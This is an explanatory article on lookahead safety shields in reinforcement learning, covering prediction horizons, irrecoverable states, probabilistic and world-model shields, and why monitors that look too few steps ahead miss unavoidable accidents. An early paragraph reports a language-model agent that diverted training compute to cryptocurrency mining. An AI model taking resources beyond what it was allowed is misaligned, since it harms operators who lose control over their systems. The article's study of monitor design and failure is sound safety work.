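# Lookahead safety monitors in reinforcement learning: predicting danger several steps ahead and grading penalties by nearness to it

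## Why must a safety monitor look beyond the next action?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A safety monitor is a separate component that judges whether the program is heading for an accident. A lookahead safety monitor examines situations several steps into the future, because many accidents become unavoidable some time before they happen. Researchers have tested such monitors mostly on simulated robots, grid worlds and video games, rather than on machines in daily use.

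### Learning by trial and error

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. For a car, the state might include its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. The actions might be to accelerate, brake or hold speed, and the reward might be the number of metres travelled.

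Later rewards usually count for less. The designer sets a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and the agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₃, for instance, is the reward three steps from now. With γ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its weight, and one 200 steps away about 13%. The same dilution applies to a negative reward for crashing.

A reinforcement learning agent starts with no information about what its actions do, so it has to try them. This exploration is one reason ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) makes the same point about industrial plants. The usual exploration methods pick some actions at random, so there is always some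 chance that one will damage the plant. A simulator can be restarted after a crash, but outside a simulator unsafe actions can do real harm, and not only to machinery. For example, *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a language-model agent that, during reinforcement learning, diverted computing capacity from its own training to mining cryptocurrency.

If an agent learns only from what has happened to it, a large negative reward for accidents can't change its behavior until it has had some. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) start from this weakness in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Engineers often know which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a robot striking its surroundings or a patient's blood glucose spiking. An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions can use that knowledge before its first accident. How far ahead it must predict depends on how early the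 accident becomes unavoidable.

### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can slow down by 5 m/s every second. It needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. If the policy picks a new action every 0.1 seconds, stopping takes 20 steps.

A monitor that checks one step ahead would reject an action only if it would bring the car into contact with the obstacle by the next step. The car moves 1 metre in each 0.1-second step, so the monitor approves every action until the obstacle is about 1 metre away. Full braking from there only slows the car from 10 m/s to √(10² − 2 × 5 × 1), or about 9.5 m/s, before it hits the obstacle.

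| Speed | Time to stop | Steps to stop | Stopping distance | Distance at which a one-step monitor objects | Impact speed if the car brakes then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 s | 20 | 10 m | about 1 m | about 9.5 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 4 s | 40 | 40 m | about 2 m | about 19.5 m/s |

Doubling the speed doubles the number of steps and quadruples the distance, while the one-step monitor gains a single metre of warning.

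The decision that matters comes much earlier and looks harmless. If the slower car is 10.5 metres from the obstacle and brakes now, it stops with half a metre to spare. If it holds its speed for one more step, it will be 9.5 metres away and need 10 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s even under full braking. A one-step check cannot tell these actions apart because neither causes a collision within the next 0.1 seconds, but a check that covers 20 steps can.

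Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, treat this as the basic problem of safety-critical control. They also use the example of a car, in their case one accelerating towards a traffic jam, and argue that the same problem arises in conversation. In their hypothetical example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot recommends taking a bowl. The advice is harmless at that moment, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A system that judged each reply only by its immediate effect would allow the advice.

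### Unsafe and irrecoverable states

Thomas and colleagues define the car's situation in general terms. The designer first labels some states unsafe, for example every state in which the car touches another object. A state is irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every possible sequence of actions from it eventually leads to an unsafe state. Whether a state is irrecoverable therefore depends on what the agent could do, not on what its current policy will do. At 10 m/s, the car is in an irrecoverable state at 9.5 metres but not at 10.5 metres, though a poor policy can still crash it from there.

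Authors use "unsafe" differently. Thomas and colleagues' formal definition also has a wider sense of the word that includes the irrecoverable states. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of safety methods for robots, uses "unsafe" in this wider sense too. It calls a drone unsafe if it is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it, even though it has not hit anything yet. It helps to keep "unsafe" for the labelled states alone, because the designer can define a collision without knowing how the car brakes, whereas listing the irrecoverable states requires that knowledge. Thomas and colleagues therefore do not ask the designer for such a list, and those states have to be found by prediction.

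Hans and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2008. They called a transition between states "fatal" if its reward fell below a set threshold, and a state "supercritical" if no policy starting from it could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. They called a state "critical", between supercritical and safe, if escape is still possible but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state, as is the case for the car at 10.5 metres.

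The paper's test case is a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, in which burning more fuel earns more reward but can set off a damaging vibration called "humming". At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level (with a small minimum value), so it grows when the fuel level is above 0.5. The agent can change the fuel level by only 0.05 per step. Suppose the turbine starts at fuel 0.9 and humming 1, where the reward is about 3.2, far above the danger threshold of −1. Even if the agent cuts the fuel as fast as it can, by the paper's equations the humming climbs to 1.7, then 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 8.9, and on the sixth step the reward drops to about −1.7. Cutting the fuel more slowly makes the humming worse. A monitor that checked only the current reward would have had no reason to react at the start, when the reward was close to its best but the danger was already unavoidable.

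### Why a limited number of steps can be enough

The definition of an irrecoverable state covers every infinite sequence of actions, which no monitor can check directly. Thomas and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that there is some number of steps, H*, within which every sequence of actions from any irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe state.

The assumption is more useful than it looks, because it also works in reverse. If even one sequence of actions gets through H* steps without a violation, the starting state cannot be irrecoverable. A question about the whole future becomes a question about a fixed stretch of it. That stretch is the monitor's horizon, H, and with perfect predictions a horizon of at least H* is sufficient. (Searching all the sequences within it is another matter, and an expensive one.)

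H* has to cover the slowest route to disaster. A car 9.9 metres from the obstacle hits it after 10 steps if it continues at 10 m/s, and after 18 if it brakes as hard as it can. H* is therefore about 20 for a car that never exceeds 10 m/s, because that is how many steps it needs to stop, and about 40 for one that reaches 20 m/s. If the car had no top speed, there would be no H*, because a faster car would always need longer to stop.

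If a monitor's horizon is too short, it can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. Suppose the monitor checks whether a car travelling at 20 m/s would avoid a collision during 20 steps of full braking, which last 2 seconds. In that time the car covers 30 metres and slows to 10 m/s. If an obstacle is 35 metres away, the monitor finds no collision and approves, although the car needs 40 metres to stop.

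*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) still uses a version of the assumption, adapted to stochastic environments: if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at or above the permitted level, then so is the probability of reaching one within H* steps. Its two examples are a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and a submarine that fails to surface and runs out of oxygen. H* is finite in both cases, but it can be large for the submarine. The crew may have hours of air left when the last chance to surface passes, and at ten decisions a second, one hour is 36,000 steps.

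Chance also makes it harder to separate recoverable states from irrecoverable ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone flying among buildings in a gusty wind. In one grid cell, the wind may push the drone into a wall whether it flies north or east. If the designer requires safety whatever the wind does, that cell is already dangerous, even though the drone would often get through. The designer can instead accept a small probability of failure, but only over a limited horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, because over an endless future even a very rare accident will eventually happen.

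*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) takes this second course. It counts a state as recoverable if a particular cautious backup policy can, with high probability and within a given number of steps, return the system to a region where the policy can keep it. This is easier to check than the original definition because it requires predicting the results of only one policy. It is also stricter. If the backup policy only brakes, a state that a driver could escape only by steering counts as unrecoverable.

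### Predicting danger and acting on the prediction

Whether a monitor examines only the next action or states up to H steps ahead, how to respond when it finds danger is a separate choice. Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter, their term for a mechanism that watches a robot and corrects its actions, into monitoring and intervention. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) adds the backup policy as a third component and finds that designers have given rather little thought to intervention. Most existing filters either let an action pass or override it entirely.

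In the earlier example, the car is at 10.5 metres, its policy proposes to hold its speed, and the monitor correctly predicts a crash. The monitor can raise an alarm, which helps only if somebody has time to respond. It can act as a shield and replace the proposed action with braking, so that the car stops. Or it can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. In that case the car drives on at 10 m/s and crashes, but the penalty falls on the step where the policy made the mistake, about one second before the collision. If the penalty is large enough, the policy may learn to brake earlier next time.

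How far ahead a monitor looks and how much control it has over the car are independent choices, and more of one does not make up for too little of the other. With a shield that fully controls the brakes but looks only one step ahead, the car still hits the obstacle at 9.5 m/s. An alarm that looks 20 steps ahead warns in time, but the car may not slow down.

However it responds, the monitor needs a label that marks the unsafe states and a way to predict whether the agent will reach one. Hsu and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of prediction. A monitor can simulate the future step by step with a dynamics model, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Or it can evaluate a function that gives the danger of a state directly, with no simulation at the time of the decision. For the braking car, one such function is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping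 distance, v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate. At 10.5 metres from the obstacle, the margin is +0.5 metres. One step later, at unchanged speed, it is −0.5 metres. The formula covers the next 20 steps without simulating them, because v²/(2b) already gives the distance the car needs to stop. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses a monitor of this type, which tracks how much room would be left if the vehicle began to brake now.

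Both routes depend on that knowledge being right. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield gives no protection against a dangerous state that its model treats as harmless, and that no shield can make up for a camera system that fails to recognise the obstacle. If the braking car is on a wet road and its brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the monitor assumes 5, its true stopping distance from 10 m/s is 12.5 metres. At 10.5 metres from the obstacle, the monitor still calculates half a metre to spare, but a car that brakes there hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

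## How does a monitor check future states when it has a simulator or a known model?

A monitor can predict the future most directly when it has an exact copy of the agent's world to experiment in. For video games, this copy can be an emulator, a program that imitates an old games console. An emulator can store the current state of a game, play on for a few steps and then return to the stored state. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used an emulator to build a shield for agents that play Atari 2600 games, without needing a description of each game's rules.

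### Searching five steps ahead in Atari games

Before each move, the bounded-prescience shield works as follows:

1. It simulates H steps of the game, with the agent's own policy choosing every action. If no unsafe state turns up, the agent goes ahead.
2. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the shield rolls the game back and tries other sequences of actions.
3. It forbids an action if every H-step sequence that begins with that action reaches an unsafe state.
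4. The agent takes whichever of the remaining actions it ranks highest.
5. If no action remains, the shield returns control to the original policy.

An Atari game has up to 18 actions at each step, so a five-step search could have to check 18⁵ (about 1.9 million) sequences. The search usually ends much sooner because it can stop at the first safe sequence, and the agent's own policy often produces one.

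Step 5 can make a collision worse. Suppose the car from the previous section is travelling at 10 m/s, its policy never brakes, and it has this shield with H = 5. When the car is 4.5 metres from the obstacle, the shield forbids it to hold its speed, because one more step at 10 m/s followed by four of braking would cover 4.6 metres. Five steps of braking would cover only 4.4 metres, so the car brakes. One step later, it is about 3.5 metres away and moving at 9.5 m/s. Five more steps of braking would now cover 4.1 metres, so the shield finds no safe sequence and returns control to the policy, which stops braking. The car hits the obstacle at 9.5 m/s, whereas it would have hit at about 7.4 m/s if it had kept braking.

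To test agents with and without the shield, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, while others are specific to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. A program labels unsafe states by reading the number of lives, the score or the colours of particular pixels. The researchers ran each agent from 30 starting conditions, making it wait for a different length of time before its first move in each. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe.

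Without a shield, the seven trained agents passed in only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent and only four were satisfied by every agent. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but a high score did not guarantee safety. The paper concludes that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were.

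The researchers then added a shield with H = 5 to two of the agents, DQN and IQN, which both choose actions by estimating the future score each action will bring. DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run both with and without the shield, and IQN violated 21. The shield worked best on the properties that the paper calls "shallow", all of which both agents satisfied in every run without further training.

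### Why missing the pins is out of reach

A property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided the violation by acting differently at most 10 frames earlier. For example, the agent in *Assault* can keep its gun from overheating by not firing, even one frame before it would overheat. In the basketball game *Double Dunk*, a player about to step out of bounds can turn back.

A five-step search cannot, however, stop an agent from missing all the pins in *Bowling*. The state becomes unsafe when the ball passes the pins, hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. At the moment of the throw, the search finds no unsafe state whichever way the agent aims, so the shield approves a bad throw as readily as a good one. By the time the miss is within five steps, the agent has already thrown the ball. A person would consider hitting at least one pin easy, and Giacobbe and colleagues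 class it as a minimum requirement for playing the game at all. Even a violation that seems easy to avoid can therefore require the agent to act long before it happens.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example on a grid. A robot that looks two squares ahead can avoid a vat of acid beside it. A nearby conveyor belt leads to another vat, which makes the belt's squares irrecoverable states, but the robot cannot tell this by looking only two squares ahead.

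### Three questions about the same future

The introduction to the Atari paper describes a shield that allows an action only if all the simulated futures that follow it are safe, but the paper's formal definition requires only one safe future. A third option is to check what the agent's own policy would do.

Suppose the car is 15 metres from the obstacle, travelling at its top speed of 10 m/s, and the monitor looks 20 steps ahead.

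- **Does a safe continuation exist?** Yes. The car can brake now and stop after 10 metres.
- **Is every continuation safe?** No. If the car held its speed for all 20 steps, it would need 20 metres.
- **Will the agent's own policy stay safe?** That depends on the policy. If it starts braking 12 metres from the obstacle, the car stops in time. If it waits until 8 metres, the car crashes.

Checking that a safe continuation exists is enough for a shield that checks again at the next step and can take over and brake when only one safe continuation is left. Until then, the policy can keep driving. This test is too weak for an alarm that might go unanswered. At 15 metres, the alarm would report no danger even if the policy was going to crash.

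Requiring every continuation to be safe protects against any mistake the agent might make, but it forbids much ordinary behaviour. Under this rule, a car that can stop in 10 metres could never come within 20 metres of an obstacle at full speed.

A monitor can forecast what will happen most directly by simulating the agent's own policy, which takes only one run in a deterministic world. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding* describes shields that simulate the policy in this way. But the forecast holds only for the current policy, which training keeps changing.

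### When the outcome depends on chance

In a deterministic game, a sequence of actions that is safe in simulation will also be safe when the agent plays it. If the game involves chance, this is no longer guaranteed, and the monitor has to work with probabilities. For example, some Atari experiments use "sticky actions", where the game has a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the agent's previous action.

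To calculate the probability of staying safe, a monitor needs a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. This model is usually a Markov decision process, in which these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite-horizon probabilistic shield for such models. The designer chooses a horizon of h steps and a risk threshold θ. The shield allows action a in state s if the agent would have a probability of at least 1 − θ of staying safe for h steps by making the safest possible choices after a.

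The calculation runs backwards from the end of the horizon. Let Vₖ(s) be the best achievable probability of staying safe when k steps remain. With no steps left, only the current state matters:

V₀(s) = 1 if s is safe, and 0 if s is unsafe.

For each additional step, an unsafe state keeps the value 0, and a safe state takes the value of its best action:

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The score that the shield compares with 1 − θ is the same sum for a single action:

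Qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₕ₋₁(s′)

Suppose a robot has to get past a drop. It can take a narrow ledge or go round, but if it goes round there is a 2% chance of taking a wrong turn and ending up on the ledge anyway. On the ledge it can walk, with a 20% chance of falling, or crawl, with a 10% chance. If it gets across, it reaches a floor where nothing can go wrong. The risk threshold is 5%, so an action needs a score of at least 0.95.

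With one step left, V₁ is 1 on the floor and 0.9 on the ledge, because crawling is the better choice on the ledge. With two steps left, taking the ledge therefore scores 0.9, and going round scores 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.998.

| Where the robot is | Action | Possible results | Score, one step ahead | Score, two steps ahead | Passes at two steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the ledge | Ledge 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | No |
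| Start | Go round | Floor 98%, ledge 2% | 1.00 | 0.998 | Yes |
| Ledge | Walk | Floor 80%, fall 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |
| Ledge | Crawl | Floor 90%, fall 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |

The two-step shield stops the robot from taking the ledge, whereas a one-step shield would allow it because the robot never falls while stepping onto the ledge. The two-step shield calculates each state's value once for each number of remaining steps and reuses it, so it doesn't have to list every path separately.

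### When no action passes

The two-step shield still lets the robot go round, and two times in a hundred the robot ends up on the ledge. Neither walking nor crawling reaches 0.95 there. The shield cannot forbid both, so it needs a rule for this case.

Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose score is within a small margin, κ, of the best available. With their default margin of 0.01, the robot has to crawl, but with a margin of 0.1 it could also walk. With either margin, the choice still depends on the risk, whereas the Atari shield lets the policy decide at this point. A probabilistic shield would need a further refinement for the car that cannot stop in time, because if every action is certain to end in a crash, all of them score zero and the rule no longer favours braking. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests the alternative of fixing an emergency action in advance,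 such as braking or landing.

An earlier design avoids the problem by comparing actions with each other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shield that allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action. The safest action always meets this condition, so the agent always has at least one action it can take. On the ledge, walking has twice the risk of crawling, so the shield allows it only if δ is 0.5 or less.

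This relative rule has a drawback when a completely safe action exists. The shield then blocks every action with any risk, however small, because a positive risk multiplied by a positive δ is always greater than zero. If δ is zero, the shield blocks nothing.

### Risk that adds up over an episode

Brorholt and colleagues state that their shield ignores the risks the agent has already taken, so with a risk threshold of 5%, more than 5% of episodes (complete runs of the task) can end in an accident. Suppose an agent meets 20 gambles in a row, each with a 5% chance of disaster, and could decline any of them and be safe from then on. The shield would allow each gamble when it came, but an agent that accepted all 20 would have a 64% chance of disaster.

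Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, analyse the problem with a smaller example. An agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a careful action with no immediate risk or a risky one with a 10% chance of disaster. In the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. Suppose the limit is 20%.

- In the first state, the risky action followed by careful behaviour has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The shield allows it.
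- In the second state, the calculation for the risky action is the same, and so is the answer.
- An agent that takes both risky actions meets disaster with a probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

The first approval depended on the agent being careful in the second state, but the shield doesn't enforce this. Each check starts again with the full 20%.

Heck and colleagues proved that even a shield that keeps a record of past risks cannot both enforce a limit on the probability of disaster for every policy and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. In each room it can choose between a safe action and one that always ends in disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both fails every time. When the agent is in room A, the shield has no information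 about what the agent would have done in room B. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with a policy that respects the limit, but if it allows the action in both rooms, it lets through a policy that exceeds the limit.

Designers therefore have to give up part of one aim. The "optimistic" shield in the paper assumes the policy would have been careful in the other room, so it allows the disastrous action in both rooms and breaks the limit. The "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst and blocks the action in both. A third approach is to decide in advance which risks to permit. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a record of the agent's behaviour. They add a permission whenever even the worst policy the enlarged shield allows would respect the limit. In the coin example, the shield might permit the disastrous action in room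 A and block it in room B.

If the shield set permissions only after the agent had entered a room, it would allow the action in both rooms. An online version therefore learns from each episode but applies the new permissions only from the next one.

The paper tests these shields in small simulated tasks. The table gives results for two of these tasks, managing a device's power supply and delivering parcels by drone, with an agent trained to maximise reward and disregard safety. The state-by-state shield in the table is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' design that limits how much risk an action may add.

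| Shield | Power management, limit 1%: risk | Actions allowed | Drone delivery, limit 20%: risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | all | 24.0% | all |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 77% | 0% | 21% |
| State-by-state check | 47.9% | all | 24.0% | all |
| Permissions added between episodes | 1.0% | 79% | 16.0% | 54% |
| Permissions worked out beforehand | 1.0% | 79% | 20.0% | 66% |

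In both tasks, the state-by-state shield allowed every action and was no safer than no shield. In several other tests it blocked every risky action, and Heck and colleagues note that its setting is hard to tune. The shields built from permissions stayed within the limit and, in the drone task, still left the agent much more freedom than a rule that allowed only the safest actions.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes the agent's remaining risk allowance part of the state. Whenever the agent acts, it must assign a new allowance to each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by probability, cannot exceed the current allowance, and no state can receive less than its own unavoidable risk.

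In the three-state example, the agent begins with an allowance of 0.2. If it takes the first risky action, the 10% chance of disaster uses up 0.1. The other 0.1 has to cover the 90% of cases in which the agent survives, so its allowance in the second state is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. A second risky action would need 0.19, so the agent can't take it with certainty, though it could choose at random and take it about one time in eight. The risk of the whole episode therefore stays within 20%, both during and after training, if the model's probabilities are correct.

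Many designers still prefer to check each state without counting past risk. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, disregard past risk to keep the calculation manageable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also argues that a shield with memory restricts an agent because of earlier risks that caused no harm. But a designer who has promised that no more than one flight in a hundred will crash has to count the flights that took a risk and landed safely, even if ignoring those risks might be reasonable when deciding what to do next.

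### Building a shield for a grid world

Until recently, using a probabilistic shield required skills that many reinforcement learning researchers lack, especially writing a formal model of the environment. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) try to remove that obstacle for MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds. Their extension, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery tiles and moving opponents, and a companion Python library, TempestPy, builds the shields.

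The user first calls a function that translates the grid world into a formal model. The library then calculates the risk of every action in every state once before training begins. In one sample program, the horizon is 15 steps and the risk threshold is 5%. Finally, the user wraps the environment in the shield, which gives the learning algorithm a list of permitted actions at each step. If none is under the threshold, the list contains only the least risky action.

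Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate the tool in two grid worlds, averaging the results over five training runs. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery tiles it has a 10% chance of sliding in a fixed direction. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training, even though each fall carried a penalty of 1.

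In the second world, an opponent patrols the grid and the agent must not be caught. The shield assumes the opponent will always make the worst possible move for the agent, and the risk threshold is zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low.

The guarantee is weaker in the lava world, where the threshold is 1%. The tool checks each state separately, so the risk of an accident can add up to more than 1% over an episode. With a threshold of zero, the total risk stays at zero however many actions the agent takes.

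However, allowing no risk can reduce the agent's reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar experiment with a simulated drone, a 20-step horizon and a 5% chance that the wind would push the drone off course. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone took a long detour around a building and earned less reward. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more than with no shield or a zero-risk shield.

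All these worlds have to be small because the tool stores every state of the model separately. One way to reduce the number of states is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. Jansen and colleagues did this for the arcade game *Pac-Man* and a simulated warehouse. The agent earns rewards by collecting tokens, and every combination of collected and uncollected tokens is a different state of the full model. Collisions depend only on the positions of the agent and anything it could hit, so the safety model can ignore the tokens. In their experiments, the safety model was at least ten billion times smaller than the full model.

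A monitor can also calculate risks for only the agent's next decision. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the shield does this while the agent carries out its current task. It examines only the states that the agent could reach within the horizon after that decision.

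## How does a monitor look ahead when it must learn how the world behaves?

With an emulator or a hand-written model, a monitor can predict what will happen before the agent has taken any actions. Most agents have neither, so the monitor has to learn a dynamics model from the agent's experience. This model is least accurate at the start of training, when the agent's policy is also at its worst.

### Imagining the next 30 steps

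An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels per step. A world model is a neural network that compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Researchers first used world models to train policies on imagined experience, which reduces how much the agent has to play the real game. In 2022 He, León and Belardinelli also used one as a safety monitor. Their method, latent shielding, simulates the agent's policy for 15 steps inside the world model and checks the imagined states for danger.

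*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* develops this idea with a world model called DreamerV3. The designer supplies only labels that say which of the states the agent has visited were unsafe. In the Atari experiments, each decision goes as follows:

1. The agent's policy proposes an action.
2. The world model generates 512 imagined futures that begin with this action and continue with the agent's policy. Each is 15 steps long.
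3. A learned predictor estimates the cost of every imagined state, where a safe state should cost nothing and an unsafe one a fixed positive amount. A safety critic, which estimates later danger without simulating it, extends the check to 30 steps.
4. The shield calculates the share of futures that contain no violation.
5. If the share is at least 99%, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise a backup policy chooses. The backup policy also learns inside the world model, but it minimises cost and ignores the reward.

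The 99% comes from a risk threshold of 10%, which the shield lowers by 9 percentage points, to 1%, in case its estimate is wrong. Six bad futures out of 512 are therefore enough to trigger a handover of control.

This shield forecasts only what the current policy will do, so it can take over earlier than necessary. If the car is 15 metres from the obstacle and its policy would brake too late, the shield takes over at once, even though the car could safely drive on for several more steps before braking.

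The paper tests the method on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Reduction | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
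| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield helped in every game, but it left thousands of violations in each. In the driving game *Enduro*, two agents with no world model and no shield did better than the shielded agent, with 129,012 and 108,000 violations. Because there was only a single run per game, some of the smaller differences could be luck.

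The scores are probably higher because obeying the safety rule is also a good way to play, as the paper also suggests. In *Seaquest* the agent steers a submarine, and the rule forbids getting hit, running out of oxygen or surfacing without a rescued diver. An earlier version of the method used a stricter rule, which also forbade surfacing with a diver while oxygen was plentiful. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) reports that the shield then cut violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040. That version also used an older world model, so the stricter rule may not account for the whole difference.

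### How small errors add up

Each imagined step starts from the result of the previous one, so an early mistake affects every later step. If a world model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, 14% of its imagined futures contain an error after 15 steps, and 26% do after 30. Designers therefore usually stop the simulation after about 15 steps and use a critic to estimate what happens beyond that point, although the critic learns from the same world model.

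Errors in physical quantities can grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose the car's dynamics model can be wrong by up to 0.05 metres in position and 0.05 m/s in speed at each step of 0.1 seconds. An error in speed at the first step shifts the predicted position at every later step. In the worst case, the position error after j steps is

0.05 × [j + 0.1 × j(j − 1)/2] metres.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
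|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest position error | 0.05 m | 0.30 m | 0.73 m | 1.95 m | 5.90 m |

At 10.5 metres from the obstacle, the car can stop with half a metre to spare, but the monitor cannot confirm this from a 20-step prediction that may be off by almost 2 metres. The same model would be accurate enough for a five-step check, but five steps are too few to predict the crash.

The main guarantee in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same dependence on the horizon. It concerns the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Suppose this distance is at most ε/n in every state, where n is the horizon. Then the shield can estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, from m imagined futures, provided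 that

m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ).

With the Atari settings of ε = 0.09 and 512 futures, δ is about 0.25, or about 0.13 if only overestimates of safety matter. About 1,300 futures would be enough for 99% confidence.

The condition on the model is much harder to meet. With n = 30, the model may misplace no more than 0.3% of the probability in any state. The paper also gives a formula for how much data is enough to learn such a model by counting outcomes. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, the formula gives about 11.5 million tries of each action in each square, at 95% confidence per square. That is more than the whole training run of one of the Atari agents. The formula is a worst-case bound, so a model may become accurate with far less data, and the paper notes that accuracy may matter only in the states relevant to safety. But training a neural world model only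 reduces its error, without showing that the error has fallen below 0.3%.

### Keeping a way back

Model predictive shielding, which Bastani introduced in 2019, simulates one step of the agent's proposed action and then a simple backup policy, such as full braking, instead of forecasting the agent's policy. If the backup policy brings the system to a safe resting state within N steps, the agent may act. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over immediately.

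For the car at 15 metres, the shield simulates one more step at 10 m/s, which leaves 14 metres, and then braking, which takes 10 metres, so it allows the action. At 10.5 metres, another step would leave 9.5 metres for a 10-metre stop, so the shield brakes.

The safety argument is by induction. The system starts in a state from which the backup policy works, and the shield permits an action only if the backup policy will still work afterwards. If the shield rejects an action, it can therefore use a backup manoeuvre that it has already checked. This argument holds however bad the agent's policy is, but it requires an exact simulation.

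A drawback is that the backup policy has no interest in the task. If a robot keeps heading for a gap in a moving wall and the shield keeps stopping it, the robot may never learn to pass through. In 2024, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed recovery with a planned one. When the shield rejects an action, a planner searches for a short sequence of actions that maximises

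r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

The rewards r come from the simulated steps, and Q is the agent's estimate of the reward after those steps. The planner may use only states from which the original backup policy could still recover. If the planner finds no plan, the original backup policy acts. Robots can then steer around obstacles that would previously have made them stop.

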